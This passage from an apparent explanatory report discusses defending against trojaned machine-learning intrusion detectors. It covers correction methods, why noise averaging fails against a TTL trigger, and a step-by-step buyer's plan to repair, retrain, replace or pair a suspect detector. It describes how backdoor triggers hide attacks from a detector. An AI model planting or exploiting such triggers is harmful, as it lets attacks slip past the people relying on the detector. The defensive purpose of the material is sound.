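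The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. But it assumes the true answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. The basic version also magnifies errors. To get an answer within δ, the model's usual error must be below δ/(20n) for n features, or δ/2,420 for 121 features. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. However, network traffic isn't evenly spread and is unlikely to follow such simple rules. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

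The earlier 2022 paper analyses the simpler idea of adding random noise to each input and averaging the verdicts. This helps only if the noise is much larger than the trigger. But the TTL trigger can reach the network as a value of 10, or ten standard deviations, and noise larger than that would obscure the feature's normal variation.

### Repair, retrain, replace or add a second detector

Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of completely removing a trojan without harming the model is still unsolved. But Bachl and colleagues consider detecting a trojan as useful as removing it, because the buyer can often switch to a model from another source.

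| Option | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the detector | An analyst's time, triggered examples and possibly some accuracy | Other triggers, or variants of the known one |
| Retrain from trusted data | Collecting and labelling traffic. Computing is cheap for a small detector | Undiscovered poison in the data, or a compromised library |
| Replace it with another supplier's product | Purchase, installation and new thresholds | A different trojan, or the same one if both suppliers used the same poisoned dataset |
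| Run an independent detector beside it | A second system and more false alerts | Attacks that both detectors miss |

A buyer with a suspect detector could proceed as follows:

1. Save the model, scaling values, training data and recent packets, and stop all updates. If the trigger is known, add a rule that raises an alert whenever it appears. The trigger then gives the attacker away, although harmless flows with the same pattern will also cause alerts.
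2. Start running an independent detector or a set of hand-written rules, and investigate an alert from either system. If the trojan hides every triggered attack from the first detector and the second catches 80% of them, the pair catches 80%. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of a million benign flows, analysts may get up to 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000.
3. Retrain if there is enough labelled traffic from a source that the suspect supplier couldn't influence. Use library versions from before the infection and new random starting values, and leave out features that the detector can do without. If the only available data is suspect, filter it first, but treat the result as less trustworthy.
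4. If retraining isn't possible, replace the detector. Ask the new supplier which datasets, pretrained models and libraries it used, and compare the answers with the records for the old one.
5. Repair the detector only if neither is possible soon, or if the trigger is well understood and the model is a random forest or a small network. Test the repair on attacks with the trigger and with variations of it. If none of 300 independent test attacks gets through because of the trigger, the true rate is probably below 1%, but only for the kinds of trigger in the test.
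6. Keep the second detector running after a repair. After retraining or replacement, the operator can switch it off once the new detector has passed the same tests, or keep it if a missed attack would cost more than the extra alerts.
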